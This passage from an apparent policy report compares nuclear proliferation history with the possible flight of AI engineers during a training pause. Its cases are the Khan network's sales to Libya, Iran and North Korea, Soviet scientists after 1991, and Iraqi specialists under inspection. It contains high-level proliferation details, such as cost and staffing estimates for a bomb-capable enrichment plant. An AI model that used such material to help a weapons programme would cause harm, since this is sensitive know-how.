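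Libya's case is the best documented, because its government gave up the programme in December 2003 and let inspectors in. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) describes two attempts. In the first, a foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a centrifuge that ran. This is a counterexample to Khan, since the expert failed despite having about ten years and a government's support.

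The second attempt began in January 1984, when Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell the technology, but the official thought it too demanding for Libya's industry. Libya bought information on the P-1 around 1990 and then felt it had overpaid. The complete machines arrived in 1997, but Libyan staff did not successfully test one until October 2000. They began building cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none by April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons.

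By then Libya had ordered 10,000 of the faster P-2s. Laufer estimates that each had about 100 parts, so the order came to around a million parts. Components began to arrive in large numbers in December 2002, but they included none of the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make. Libya also received documents on how to design and manufacture a bomb, but the IAEA concluded that Libya had no ability to make the components. The network reportedly earned more than $100 million from these sales.

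Iran began with far less. It showed the IAEA a handwritten offer from 1987 for drawings, a sample machine and parts for 2,000 centrifuges, but said it had received only some pieces of two dismantled machines and the accompanying papers. JAEA's *核不拡散ニュース No.0076* summarises Iran's account, in which only three researchers worked on the project until 1993. Iran had reasons to understate what it bought and did, but a cascade of 164 Iranian machines did not enrich uranium until 2006, nineteen years after the offer. By September 2008, when the IAEA closed most of its questions about Libya, Iran was running a unit of 3,000 machines and five more cascades of 164 at Natanz, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA*.

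Libya received the most hardware from the Khan network but achieved the least. Iran spent two decades training people and learning to make the parts, while Libya tried to buy a finished plant. The network had agreed to make and assemble the centrifuges, then install and run them outside Tripoli, which would have kept Libya dependent on Khan's advice for years.

### Foreign help or domestic skill

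Fitzpatrick edited *Nuclear Black Markets*, a 2007 dossier on the network from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He rejects the popular description of the network as a nuclear Wal-Mart, since it is known to have sold only centrifuge technology and, at least once, a weapon design. But he thinks Khan significantly lowered the technical barriers by selling equipment freely and putting designs on computer disks. He also suggested in 2007 that Libya could have had a bomb by then if its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had not given up the weapons program. The IAEA's findings make that date look much too early, because Libya had no rotors for its new centrifuges and no finished cascade of old ones.

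Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that a state needs a supplier like Khan to build centrifuges. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently, and most never went on to build weapons. Kemp estimates, in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, for as little as $20 million. Libya reportedly paid the Khan network more than $100 million and never enriched any uranium.

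According to Kemp, the hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, goes further and argues that Khan's help slowed proliferation. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler centrifuge to build one from the plans Khan brought. That design joined several tubes with flexible bellows into one long rotor, which vibrated dangerously at certain speeds as it accelerated. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices of materials and tolerances. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that designed a simple one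 themselves.

That comparison may be unfair to Khan. Countries able to design their own machine probably already had better engineers and factories, and Montgomery observes that those who seek help are often the least able to use it. A short, simple rotor also enriches less, so a plant needs more of them. Khan's designs may have been less outdated than Montgomery says. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on the history of nuclear power, a secret 1979 Dutch government report found that he had obtained parts of a very advanced design called the 4M, but the version given to parliament left this out.

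North Korea fits Montgomery's argument least well, because it chose the better of Khan's two designs and learned to make the parts itself. He replies that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so centrifuges cannot have hastened it. But Fitzpatrick points out that the enrichment deal with Khan led to the collapse of an agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme. So the sale may have indirectly helped North Korea produce the 2006 bomb.

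These scholars disagree partly about what each country would have done without Khan, which nobody can observe, but they all agree that the buyer's own organisation mattered. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that Khan's designs and suppliers were useful to states that could already run a large technical project, and nearly useless to one that could not.

### How he got away with it

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started at FDO, because he asked about technical matters outside his own work. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, also reported him. Veerman said that in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) establishes that Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year to report his suspicions of a foreign colleague. He saw no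 sign that anyone acted.

In September 1976, after Khan had left, Veerman repeated his suspicions in detail to the parent company's directors in the presence of a Dutch security service officer. The following year he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. He later told the security service that a director had advised him to burn it. FDO dismissed him in 1978, officially for lack of work. In 1986 the national ombudsman ruled that the dismissal did not directly result from his giving information to the security service, but the Dutch authority for whistleblowers later found it plausible that his warnings and his dismissal were connected.

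Veerman's experience is a warning for any pause that relies on whistleblowers, as Scher's proposals do, because the Dutch had an informant while Khan was still in his job and the information didn't help them.

The Dutch may have chosen not to arrest Khan because American officials asked them not to. Ruud Lubbers, a minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. The US State Department declined to discuss it. Laufer also reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

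Export law was just as weak. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, reports that a law student identified Van Doorne, a Dutch transmission manufacturer, as the company that had shipped some 6,200 hard steel tubes to Pakistan. Van Doorne had no export licence and had kept shipping after the government warned it, orally and in writing, to stop. Its manager called the tubes very common. A Dutch official admitted that steel tubing did not generally need a licence, though traders were expected to consider possible nuclear uses and apply for one.

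In 1979 the *Washington Post* reported that Khan had left Almelo with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints (Mian, 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). The United States cut off aid to Pakistan that April, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it wanted Pakistan as an ally and imposed no serious sanctions. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors did not try again. By 2005 the courts could no longer find his criminal file.

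Khan was publicly known as a suspect for about 25 years before anyone shut down his network. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, Montgomery writes, and had infiltrated the network deeply. They let it run until October 2003, when they had the ship *BBC China* stopped with parts for 1,000 centrifuges on board. Waiting helped them trace the whole network, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. But Libya received the bomb design documents, which are harder to recover than a cargo, in late 2001 or early 2002, while the agencies were watching.

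In February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, and he was placed under house arrest. Of about 40 people publicly identified as having worked with him, only a few were in prison in 2007, according to Fitzpatrick.

### Centrifuge designs and training code

An AI engineer could pass on written knowledge much faster than Khan did. Khan's blueprints were useless until someone made or bought the parts, but training code can run the same day on the right chips. Even in Khan's case, the IAEA warned in 2008 that much of the network's information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form and therefore easier to spread. A stolen model is a more extreme case because its file can be copied without limit, whereas enriched uranium, the nearest thing Khan could have sold, can be used only once.

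AI hardware is easier to assemble than a centrifuge plant, but its supply should be easier to control. AI chips are sold finished, and the 20,000 that might train a model close to today's frontier would fit in 2,500 servers of eight, which would be far simpler to put together than Libya's million loose parts. Khan could choose among nearly 100 suppliers, many of whom sold ordinary industrial goods, whereas one company makes almost all advanced AI chips. Kemp thinks controls on centrifuge technology have failed because most countries can now build a 1960s centrifuge. Few countries could build a modern chip factory during a pause, so a ban on sales should work better for chips, at least against states that have not already bought or smuggled enough of them.

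An AI engineer who joined a state without data specialists, infrastructure staff or competent managers would probably fail, as did the expert who spent years in Libya in the 1980s. AI models that write code could do the work of some of the missing engineers, but Kemp's diagnosis suggests that a shortage of engineers was only part of Libya's problem.

Khan also had the backing of Pakistan, which gave him a laboratory, money, diplomatic cover and protection from foreign courts. He had been running a state programme for about ten years before he made his first known sale. A lone AI engineer would have no spare chips to sell and no government to shield her. The closer parallel is someone who builds up a non-participating state's programme early in a pause and later starts advising others. A pause lasting decades would leave time for that. She could also sell code and advice from the start, without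 waiting for surplus equipment.

AI know-how would stay useful for years to a government that wanted to break a pause, because the government would only have to exceed a fixed limit. The methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would still be good enough for that ten years after their publication. An AI company that used five-year-old training methods would fall far behind its competitors, whereas Iran was still running centrifuges in 2008 based on designs from the early 1970s, but a government breaking a pause wouldn't have to keep up with those companies.

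Montgomery's argument that borrowed designs can mislead the borrower may apply here. An engineer used to Google's chips and software might persuade a state with different chips to copy Google's system when a simpler one would suit it better. High-Flyer did well by designing its own software for a cheaper cluster. But the wrong choice would probably delay an AI programme less than it delayed Pakistan, because engineers can rewrite a training program in weeks or months, while Pakistan had to change its materials, suppliers and machine tools.

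Investigators would have less to follow than they did with Khan. His customers all used similar parts, and agents could track a shipment from the Malaysian factory that made it to the ship that carried it. An engineer with training code on a small drive would leave no such trail until the buyer started gathering chips. Before then, the best chance of catching her would be if a colleague reported her, as Veerman reported Khan, and their employer listened.

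## What did Soviet weapons scientists do when their funding collapsed?

Khan had a government's backing when he sold know-how, but tens of thousands of Soviet weapons scientists lost most of their government's support when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Western officials feared that some would sell what they knew. Those who left their institutes mainly moved to the West, went into business or quit science. Only a few are known to have helped, or tried to help, Iran or North Korea.

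### How many there were and what they earned

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) cites an estimate that 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists worked at several hundred Soviet weapons institutes at the time of the collapse. Even the lower figure is about nine times the 3,300 engineers a pause might leave idle, and the estimate excludes thousands of junior scientists and technicians. Ten closed cities formed the core of the nuclear weapons complex. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), about 760,000 people lived in these cities, of whom 122,000 worked in the main nuclear enterprises.

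State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) reports that some scientists earned $7 a month or less and many went unpaid for long periods. The average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month, and inflation had made most savings almost worthless. The scientists had also lost status. In Soviet times, the elite among them had access to special shops and trips to foreign conferences.

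### Where they went

By 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, and by about a third in industry and higher education. Directors at some weapons institutes told GAO that half their staff had left within two years, mostly junior scientists, technicians and support staff. These institutes therefore kept many experienced designers but lost people who could have learned from them.

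According to the Carnegie Endowment, many leading scientists took top positions in the United States and Europe, while thousands of others left science altogether. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran call the arrivals in the United States the country's largest sudden influx of scientists and ideas since the Second World War. They found little evidence that the influx made the scientists already there more productive, which resembles the finding about the German chemists of the 1930s.

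The best-documented attempt to recruit a whole group of scientists began in April 1991, when North Koreans approached a Russian physicist, Anatoliy Rubtsov, at a seminar in Beijing. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* reports that the North Korean embassy in Moscow then paid him to find scientists. From February 1992 he recruited in Miass, a city in the Urals where the Makeyev Design Bureau developed missiles for submarines. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month, roughly 60 to 150 times the average Russian wage a year later.

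Rubtsov posed as a government official. A Russian security officer quoted in The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* said the Miass bureau was short of money and its staff were interested. Ten staff members visited North Korea in August to check that the offer was real. In October police stopped 32 engineers at a Moscow airport, and a second group in November brought the total to 64. The authorities held the October group at a rest house for two months, then sent them home. Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats and threatened to suspend relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile or nuclear specialists.

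The Center for Nonproliferation Studies compiled this account from press reports, which disagree on some details. South Korean radio also reported that Russia had stopped 36 nuclear physicists at an airport, but accounts differ on which one. It is unclear whether stopping the engineers kept their knowledge out of North Korea. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* reports evidence that Makeyev designs reached North Korea, but describes it as partly circumstantial.

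**Iran.** Vyacheslav Danilenko worked for almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two main Soviet centres for designing nuclear weapons. Albright, Brannan and colleagues write in *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?* that he was in Iran from 1996 until 2002. They identify him as the foreign expert who, according to the IAEA in November 2011, may have helped Iran develop the explosive system that sets off a nuclear weapon. Gorwitz notes in *Vyacheslav Danilenko* that the head of the Iranian centre responsible for weapon design had hired him.

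Danilenko's speciality had a peaceful use. He had helped discover how to make tiny diamonds by compressing graphite with explosives, which requires much the same understanding of shock waves as compressing the core of a nuclear bomb. He told RFE/RL that the accusations were "black PR" and that he knew nothing of nuclear physics, but he admitted to the IAEA that he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes. Gorwitz argues that Danilenko had reason to expect this, but concedes that public sources do not show how much he passed on.

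Scientists could also sell knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreigners came to study weapons technology at institutions in the former Soviet states. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security. An AI engineer could teach a foreign team by video call, which would be much harder to notice than a class of foreign students.

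Even a hundred such cases would be only one in 300 senior scientists, using the lowest estimate of how many there were. But successful secret moves leave fewer records than failed ones, so the true number of cases may be much higher.

### What Western governments paid for

The United States responded with a group of programmes known as Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators who championed them. Most of the effort went into work such as destroying missiles and securing stores of nuclear material. Annual spending on such programmes grew from $400 million in 1992 to about $1.8 billion in 2004, according to Government Executive's *Auditors chide coordination of threat reduction programs* (2005). A much smaller part paid for redirection programmes, which give weapons specialists civilian work so that they do not sell their skills. The State Department ran the American side of two international science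 centres, and the Energy Department ran two schemes of its own.

| Programme | Money spent or committed | People it paid | Main problem auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, funding projects from 1994 and 1995 | $328.5 million from all donors by March 2001 | About 21,000 senior scientists | Mostly part-time work, with no check on what else people did |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, from 1994 | $63.5 million by June 1998 | 16,770 by April 2007, on the department's count | Many participants claimed no weapons experience |
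| Nuclear Cities Initiative, 1998–2006 | $15.9 million by December 2000 | About 370 by then | Most of the money stayed in the United States |

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine followed a year later. Together, the two centres cost about $15,600 per senior scientist over seven years, including equipment and junior colleagues' pay.

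A team that wanted a grant sent a proposal through its institute to its own government, which had to approve it and certify the senior members' weapons experience. American officials then reviewed it for scientific merit and possible military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They also tried to avoid teams in which fewer than half of the scientists were senior weapons specialists. For one meeting in March 2001, they found 92 of 148 proposals met their criteria, but they had money for only 31.

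The centres paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax free, directly into their bank accounts. That was about five times the average Russian wage. But twenty days at the higher rate came to $440, less than a third of the lowest salary Rubtsov had offered in 1992. A determined recruiter could therefore outbid the grants, though they could make it easier for scientists to stay.

Staff from the centres visited every project at least once, checked timesheets and interviewed scientists in private, but had to give 20 to 35 days' notice. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, almost half worked on them for 50 days or fewer and only 207 worked full time. The centres knew little about what participants did the rest of the time. The agreements let Russian participants continue nuclear weapons research at their institutes, and auditors could not tell whether they also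 had other employers. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never applied, so the programme could not reach some of the people who worried American officials most.

The programmes had a benefit that job counts don't measure. The State Department told the U.S. Senate in testimony that redirecting biological weapons scientists had given the United States more access to their work. Inspectors of a training pause might value such access as much as the jobs.

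The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention paid scientists for research while looking for an American company to turn the results into permanent jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that only 37% of the money had reached institutes in the former Soviet states. American laboratories had spent most of the rest running and overseeing the program. Some of the scientists it paid were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction.

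Eight years later, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 projects with complete payment records. Of their 6,453 participants, 54% claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 15% were born in 1970 or later, which made them too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The auditors did not choose the projects at random, and some laboratory officials said participants had been told not to discuss their weapons work, so the true share without experience may be lower. But the department's checks on participants were weak. On a project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, only five of the 18 people it had reviewed were among the 24 who got paid.

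The department also claimed to have helped create 2,790 private jobs. Almost a third were part time, and nobody had verified the total. One institute that reported 350 jobs told the auditors it employed no more than 160 people in the work. A project that supposedly created 510 jobs had at most 12 people left.

Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, some of whom might otherwise have moved to the West. GAO considered this contrary to the scheme's purpose. Officials at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, replied that younger scientists were worth including because older colleagues could pass on their expertise to them. A grant that keeps a young scientist at a weapons institute may keep her from going to Iran, but it also slows the loss of expertise at an institute that the United States wanted Russia to shrink. Redirecting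 idled AI engineers would involve the same trade-off if their new jobs kept up their skills.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative was meant to help Russia close part of its weapons complex by creating other work in the closed cities. Russian officials said they needed 30,000 to 50,000 jobs. After two years the programme employed about 370 people, mostly part time, and most of the scientists it paid were still doing weapons work on a Russian government salary. About half of its projects, including school exchanges and deliveries of medical equipment, were never meant to create jobs for the scientists. American officials hoped these would attract investors, but none of the industry representatives who spoke to GAO said such projects would make them more likely to invest.

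These schemes were also hard to end. By 2007 the Russian economy had recovered, and a senior Russian nuclear official said the Energy Department's help was no longer relevant. The department had acknowledged that the number of weapons experts at risk had fallen from about 60,000 to 35,000. But it had no plan to end its scheme, and had extended it to scientists in Iraq and Libya.

### Who said they would work in Iran or North Korea

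The auditors could count grants, but not how many offers scientists refused because of them. GAO's November 2001 testimony, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, attributed this to Russian restrictions on access and the difficulty of judging how aid had changed anyone's motives. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to measure the grants' effect by asking the scientists.

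A survey in 2002 and 2003 covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. A summary of a lecture by Ball, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that 21% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. The figure was 12% among people with a Western grant and 25% among the rest. Since half the sample had received grants, those two rates would average 18.5% rather than 21%, so they may come from a slightly different sample. People who had worked on weapons were as willing to move as others, while older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing.

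Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference is large, but the donors did not award grants at random. Scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or closer ties to the West, and either would make Tehran less attractive. Ball and Gerber partly address this by reporting that recipients of Western grants were also less willing than scientists who had only Russian grants. Failed applicants would be a more informative comparison, since they had also wanted Western money, but there were only about 70 of them. The programme that ran the science centres also paid for the survey, so it had an interest in the result.

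The survey left out the nuclear ministry's institutes, and with them the bomb designers, because the ministry refused access. It was also done a decade after the worst of the crisis and could not include people who had already left.

Even a perfect sample would show only what people said they would consider. If 21% of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had been willing to go, there would have been 6,300 to 15,750 potential recruits, far more than the number of known moves. Perhaps few recruiters came, or Russian police and security services stopped those who tried to leave. Many respondents might have changed their minds when faced with moving their families to Pyongyang. Others may have hidden their willingness from the interviewer. The question also covered only moving abroad, so someone willing to train Iranian students in St Petersburg could truthfully have answered no.

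### What a $500 grant did

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) measured what scientists did rather than what they said. In 1993 the financier George Soros funded emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary, for more than 28,000 scientists. Applicants needed three articles in qualifying journals since 1988. Ganguli used this rule to compare scientists who just qualified with similar scientists who just missed out. For example, a physicist with three articles, the earliest from 1988, might qualify, while a colleague with three articles, the earliest from 1987, would not.

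Not everyone who qualified applied, so being just above the cutoff raised the chance of a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the grant itself, Ganguli divided the difference in outcomes between people just above and just below the cutoff by that increase. If those just above it later published 0.4 more articles on average, a grant added more than 2.5 articles. The division also magnifies errors more than sixfold, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their exact size.

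In the 2011 version of the paper, a grant led to 4.8 extra articles between 1994 and 2002, compared with a total of 3.5 for scientists just below the cutoff. It also raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from about half. The effect on staying in science appeared only outside Moscow, where people had fewer other grants and jobs available. In the published version, the grants again more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and kept people in science.

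The effect on emigration was less consistent. Among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, the $500 grant reduced emigration by 32 percentage points, but Ganguli found no significant effect overall. A further $1,000 for the research teams of the best scientists made the team leaders 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive, and therefore attractive to foreign employers. A government that paid idled engineers to keep up their skills could likewise make them more sought after abroad.

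Soros's grants went to basic scientists, few of whom had secrets to sell. Ganguli counted anyone who stopped publishing as having left science. A weapons designer who never published would not appear in publication data, and neither would most frontier AI engineers.

### Would AI engineers behave the same way?

Ganguli attributes the large effect of the grants to how little money there was for so many skilled people. AI engineers would begin a pause with savings and other well-paid offers, so a payment worth a few weeks' salary would change few of their decisions. Matching Jane Street's base salary for all 3,300 idled engineers would cost about $1 billion a year.

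But recruiters would also find AI engineers harder to tempt with money. Rubtsov's lowest offer was nearly 60 times the average Russian wage. Sixty times Jane Street's base salary would be $18 million a year. A non-participating state might pay that to a few members of the core group, but not to a whole team.

Poverty would therefore be a weaker motive than it was in Miass, but ambition could be a stronger one. Soviet physicists who wanted to keep doing physics could move to the United States or Israel. During a pause, pretraining researchers who cared more about the work than the pay could continue it only with the employers that the agreement was meant to keep them away from.

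Engineers might also leave because they think the pause is wrong. Most of the Russians in the survey put their country's interests above their own, and a majority favoured controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad. Frontier AI staff come from many countries, and some may believe that stopping AI costs lives by delaying new medicines. They could help a covert programme with a clear conscience, and a grant would not change their minds.

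A pause could also wipe out much of the engineers' wealth if they held it in AI company shares. They would still be far richer than the Soviet scientists whose savings disappeared, but an engineer who had expected $10 million and was left with a salary might feel cheated, and a foreign employer could offer to make up the loss. Nobody has surveyed AI engineers about any of this.

AI engineers could also act faster. The Miass engineers depended on a middleman to arrange their jobs and travel, and the police had months to learn of the plan. An AI engineer with savings, a passport and foreign colleagues could arrange a move herself within days.

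## What happened to Iraq's weapons scientists under inspection and after the 2003 invasion?

Iraq is a closer comparison to a training pause than the former Soviet Union is, because its government gave up a forbidden programme while most of the staff stayed in the country under foreign inspection. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council banned its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. For twelve years the government kept many of the specialists employed, often in their old groups. Their weapons skills still decayed, but American intelligence agencies came to believe that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The specialists scattered after the American-led invasion of March 2003. Investigators know of very few who went on to make weapons for anyone else, but they lost track of many.

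### Keeping the teams together

Iraq's nuclear programme had several thousand staff when it ended in early 1991. They had one centrifuge running on a test stand, and a separate plant had produced micrograms of enriched uranium using electromagnets. The fullest account of what the staff did next is *Nuclear*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report by Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion.

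Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran the Military Industrialization Commission, which controlled the state arms factories. From 1992 he moved nuclear staff into its companies, often as whole groups. By 1997 the nuclear programme's chemists worked together at a company called Ibn Sina, its materials scientists at Al Raya and its centrifuge specialists at Al Majd. Some of the new work resembled the old. For example, the chemists at Ibn Sina purified phosphoric acid with processes much like those for extracting uranium.

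A scientist from the old programme said Kamel wanted to keep its researchers together for a future programme. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who took over the arms commission in 1997, said managers placed people where their skills fitted. The Iraq Survey Group found no clear evidence of the intent the scientist described. Both explanations may be true, because Iraq needed its engineers to rebuild the country after the bombing.

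The government also forbade former nuclear staff to leave their jobs or the country, and for years paid them more than their colleagues. Huwaysh abolished that premium, but around 2000 Saddam began asking after the nuclear staff, whom he called "my people", and raised salaries. A separate law gave selected scientists cash grants twice a year. The Iraq Survey Group's *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report* (2005) describes a list of 136 intended recipients, of whom 48 had worked on banned weapons before 1991. Universities took in other former staff and some of their equipment. The arms commission placed about 40 research projects with universities in 1997 and about 3,200 in 2002.

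### Did the skills last?

Duelfer's report concludes that the new jobs helped scientists "maintain their weapons knowledge base", but also that the programme's "intellectual capital decayed". Both can be true if they apply to different skills. A chemist who purified phosphoric acid practised general techniques that a uranium plant would need, but the investigators found no sign that anybody had developed centrifuges after 1991.

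The best example of a project that preserved skills is a rail gun, which fires a projectile with electromagnetic force. Khalid Ibrahim Said, who had led the design of Iraq's nuclear weapon, started the project in 1999 to shoot down the American and British aircraft that patrolled Iraq. The work required high-speed photography and flash X-rays, which bomb designers also use. He told a colleague that one aim was to train a new generation in applied physics, and investigators found a ten-year plan to recruit students. At best, the gun fired a 28-gram piece of plastic at 885 metres per second, about as fast as a rifle bullet. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, thought it ridiculous as an anti-aircraft weapon and said younger scientists could not tell the difference between showing that an idea worked and being able to manufacture it.

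This is only modest evidence that know-how decays. Nobody tested the scientists' skills, and many of the officials who described the decline were prisoners with reason to play down what they had kept. Iraq also lost its equipment, money and imports at the same time. A government that broke a training pause would still have its chips and code, so it might recover much faster. But Iraq had never operated a centrifuge plant, so its teams had less joint experience to lose than an AI company's staff.

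### What inspectors learned from papers and people

The IAEA inspected Iraq's nuclear work, and a UN commission called UNSCOM inspected its other weapons programmes. At first, the inspectors learned most from what they seized. Iraq concealed its enrichment programme until they got hold of some of its electromagnetic enrichment equipment in the summer of 1991. It admitted to a planned bomb factory only after they seized documents that September.

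Kamel's defection to Jordan in August 1995 achieved more than years of questioning had. The Iraqi government could no longer control what he revealed, so it handed over a large collection of documents and equipment and seems to have cooperated much more fully from then on. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be broadly true. He returned to Iraq six months later, and his relatives killed him within days, which probably discouraged other informants.

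By 1997 the IAEA had a coherent technical picture of Iraq's nuclear programme but still lacked the centrifuge papers. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge work, had buried blueprints and key parts in a barrel in his garden in 1991. He lied to inspectors repeatedly and once hid behind a wall for hours to avoid a surprise visit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit* (2004). The CIA (2003) said inspectors had interviewed him as recently as 2002 and he had revealed nothing. The Washington Times (2003) reported that David Kay, a former inspector, told CNN that normal inspections could never have found the barrel.

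Obeidi said that Kamel had approved the hiding place and that Saddam's son Qusay had confirmed the order in 1992. After that, nobody contacted Obeidi about it. Al-Saadi said scientists who kept such things at home were acting on their own, and investigators could not show that the government still knew about the barrel. Obeidi had a reason to present the barrel as part of a state plan, because he was using it to bargain. In 2003 he exchanged its contents for refuge in the United States, where the CIA also took eight of his relatives.

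The barrel would have saved a new programme some time, but Iraq would still have had to build more than a thousand centrifuges.

**Interviews abroad.** In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis outside the country and to take their families along. The American government pressed them to use it, since a scientist with children in Baghdad could hardly speak freely. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, objected that he would not abduct people or run a defection agency. No interview abroad took place before the war. The day after the attack on Iraq began, the US Senate passed a bill to admit up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists and their families in exchange for information (Agres 2003).

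Obeidi's behaviour suggests that such offers can work, because he came forward when he had a chance of asylum. But Saddam's security services had also just collapsed, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. If he had talked in 2002, he could have disclosed only an old set of parts, and American officials who expected a current programme might have concluded that he was lying. Interviews with AI researchers under a pause would have the same weakness, since an honest denial can sound like a rehearsed one.

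### Why Washington saw an active programme

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They cited its efforts to re-establish a group of weapons staff as evidence, but gave more weight to aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. Iraq had almost certainly bought the tubes for rockets. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to investigate the failure, found that the analysts had believed what they reported and "were simply wrong". According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), Duelfer found that the assessments of Iraq's capabilities were mostly incorrect but the analysis of Saddam's intentions was probably accurate.

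Even Huwaysh, a senior Iraqi, wrongly suspected that Saddam was restarting the nuclear programme. Around 2001 Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission asked his organisation to buy it some precise machine tools. He was suspicious partly because two former members of the programme were behind the purchase, but he had no firm evidence. The employees who chose the tools described them as cheap Taiwanese machines, and Iraq had declared them to the UN.

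Iraq also made harmless work look suspicious. In the early 1990s engineers at the arms commission built an earlier rail gun that was well within UN limits, but they hid it whenever inspectors visited. Said's project was also secret, and one scientist who worked on it said the secrecy was meant to make it seem important.

Keeping old teams together contributed to the mistake, but the tubes and the secrecy probably mattered more. There were also no inspectors in Iraq from December 1998 until November 2002. Less than four months after they returned, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A reserve team of AI engineers might cause similar alarm, and access to its offices and computers would probably be the best way for outsiders to check what it was doing.

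Iraq's remaining teams left it less able to restart its nuclear programme than outsiders feared. Senior Iraqis assumed that Saddam would restart the programme once the UN lifted its sanctions, and he still had many of the people who had worked on it. But they would have had to redevelop the centrifuge, build thousands of machines and produce tonnes of uranium gas to feed them.

### Looting, arrests and killings

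Before the invasion, the State Department's *Future of Iraq* study recommended converting the military factories and their staff to civilian production. But in January 2003 President Bush put the Pentagon in charge of post-war Iraq, and the study's director soon lost his place on the planning team, according to Liimatainen's *Cooperative Threat Reduction for Conventional Weapons Expertise* (2014). The occupation authorities ignored the arms commission for nearly a year, during which looters wrecked many of its factories. In April 2004 the authorities transferred almost 50,000 of its employees to the finance ministry on much lower pay, which in practice left them unemployed.

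American forces were meanwhile hunting some of the specialists. Their blacklist had more than 300 names, but they publicised only 55, so scientists could not know whether they were wanted, and many hid. By March 2005 the Americans had detained 105 people on the list, which included some opponents of Saddam. Interrogators changed so often that some prisoners had four in succession and answered the same questions dozens of times. The most senior prisoners could also talk to each other and agree on their stories.

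The detentions gave other scientists good reason to stay away. In early 2004 officials released the body of Mohammad al-Izmerly, a chemistry professor, with a death certificate that listed natural causes. Hunter and Salama report in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* that an autopsy for his family found he had died of a blunt injury to the head. The Americans held Huda Ammash, whom they suspected of making anthrax weapons, for two and a half years, then released her without charge.

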